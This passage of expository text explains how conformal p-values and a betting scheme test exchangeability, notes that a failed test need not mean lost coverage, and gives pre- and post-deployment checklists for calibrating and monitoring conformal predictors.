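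Conformal p-values can also be used to test exchangeability. The user computes a smoothed p-value for each new score by comparing it with all earlier ones, then adds the score to the collection. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The user bets against this by starting with a capital of 1 and multiplying it by $1.5 - p$ after each p-value $p$. The average multiplier is 1 when $p$ is uniform, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the scores grow, small p-values become common and the capital rises. For example, if the errors are normal and their standard deviation jumps from 1 to 1.5 just after the betting starts, the capital typically takes about 60 examples to reach 100, given a large collection of earlier scores.

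Different bets are better at detecting different kinds of change, and no bet detects them all. A test that raises no alarm therefore shows only that one kind of departure was not large enough to detect, and it does not rule out a change in future data.

An alarm doesn't prove that coverage has fallen. Barber and colleagues give an example in which independent binary labels have probability $0.5 + \epsilon$ of being 1 at even steps and $0.5 - \epsilon$ at odd steps. With enough data, anyone can tell that this sequence is not exchangeable, yet ordinary conformal prediction loses at most $4\epsilon$ of coverage, or two percentage points if $\epsilon = 0.005$.

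### A checklist

Before deployment:

1. Write down what will be new in use (a visit, a patient, a hospital or a later month), and split the data by that unit.
2. Remove duplicates, or keep all copies on one side of the split, before selecting features or fitting anything.
3. Make every choice about the model, the features and the score without the calibration examples.
4. Count independent groups, not rows, when checking whether the calibration set is large enough.
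5. If the predictor will face future data, calibrate on recent examples and test on later ones.
6. If unlabelled objects from the new population are available, compare them with the calibration objects. Use weights only if the labels for given objects are unlikely to have changed, and check the effective sample size.
7. Fix any rule for selecting cases, and calibrate on the examples that pass it.

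After deployment:

1. Obtain labels for a random sample of cases, including those that the system would normally reject.
2. Track misses over the whole history and over a recent window, overall and in important groups, with limits that allow for repeated looks.
3. Watch the objects, the model's confidence and the size of the sets for changes while labels are still on their way.
4. After an alarm, look for the cause before choosing a remedy. Fresh calibration data fix a leak or a one-time change, and continuing drift calls for recent weights or online updates.
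5. Until new labels are available, stop quoting the old coverage figure for the affected cases.
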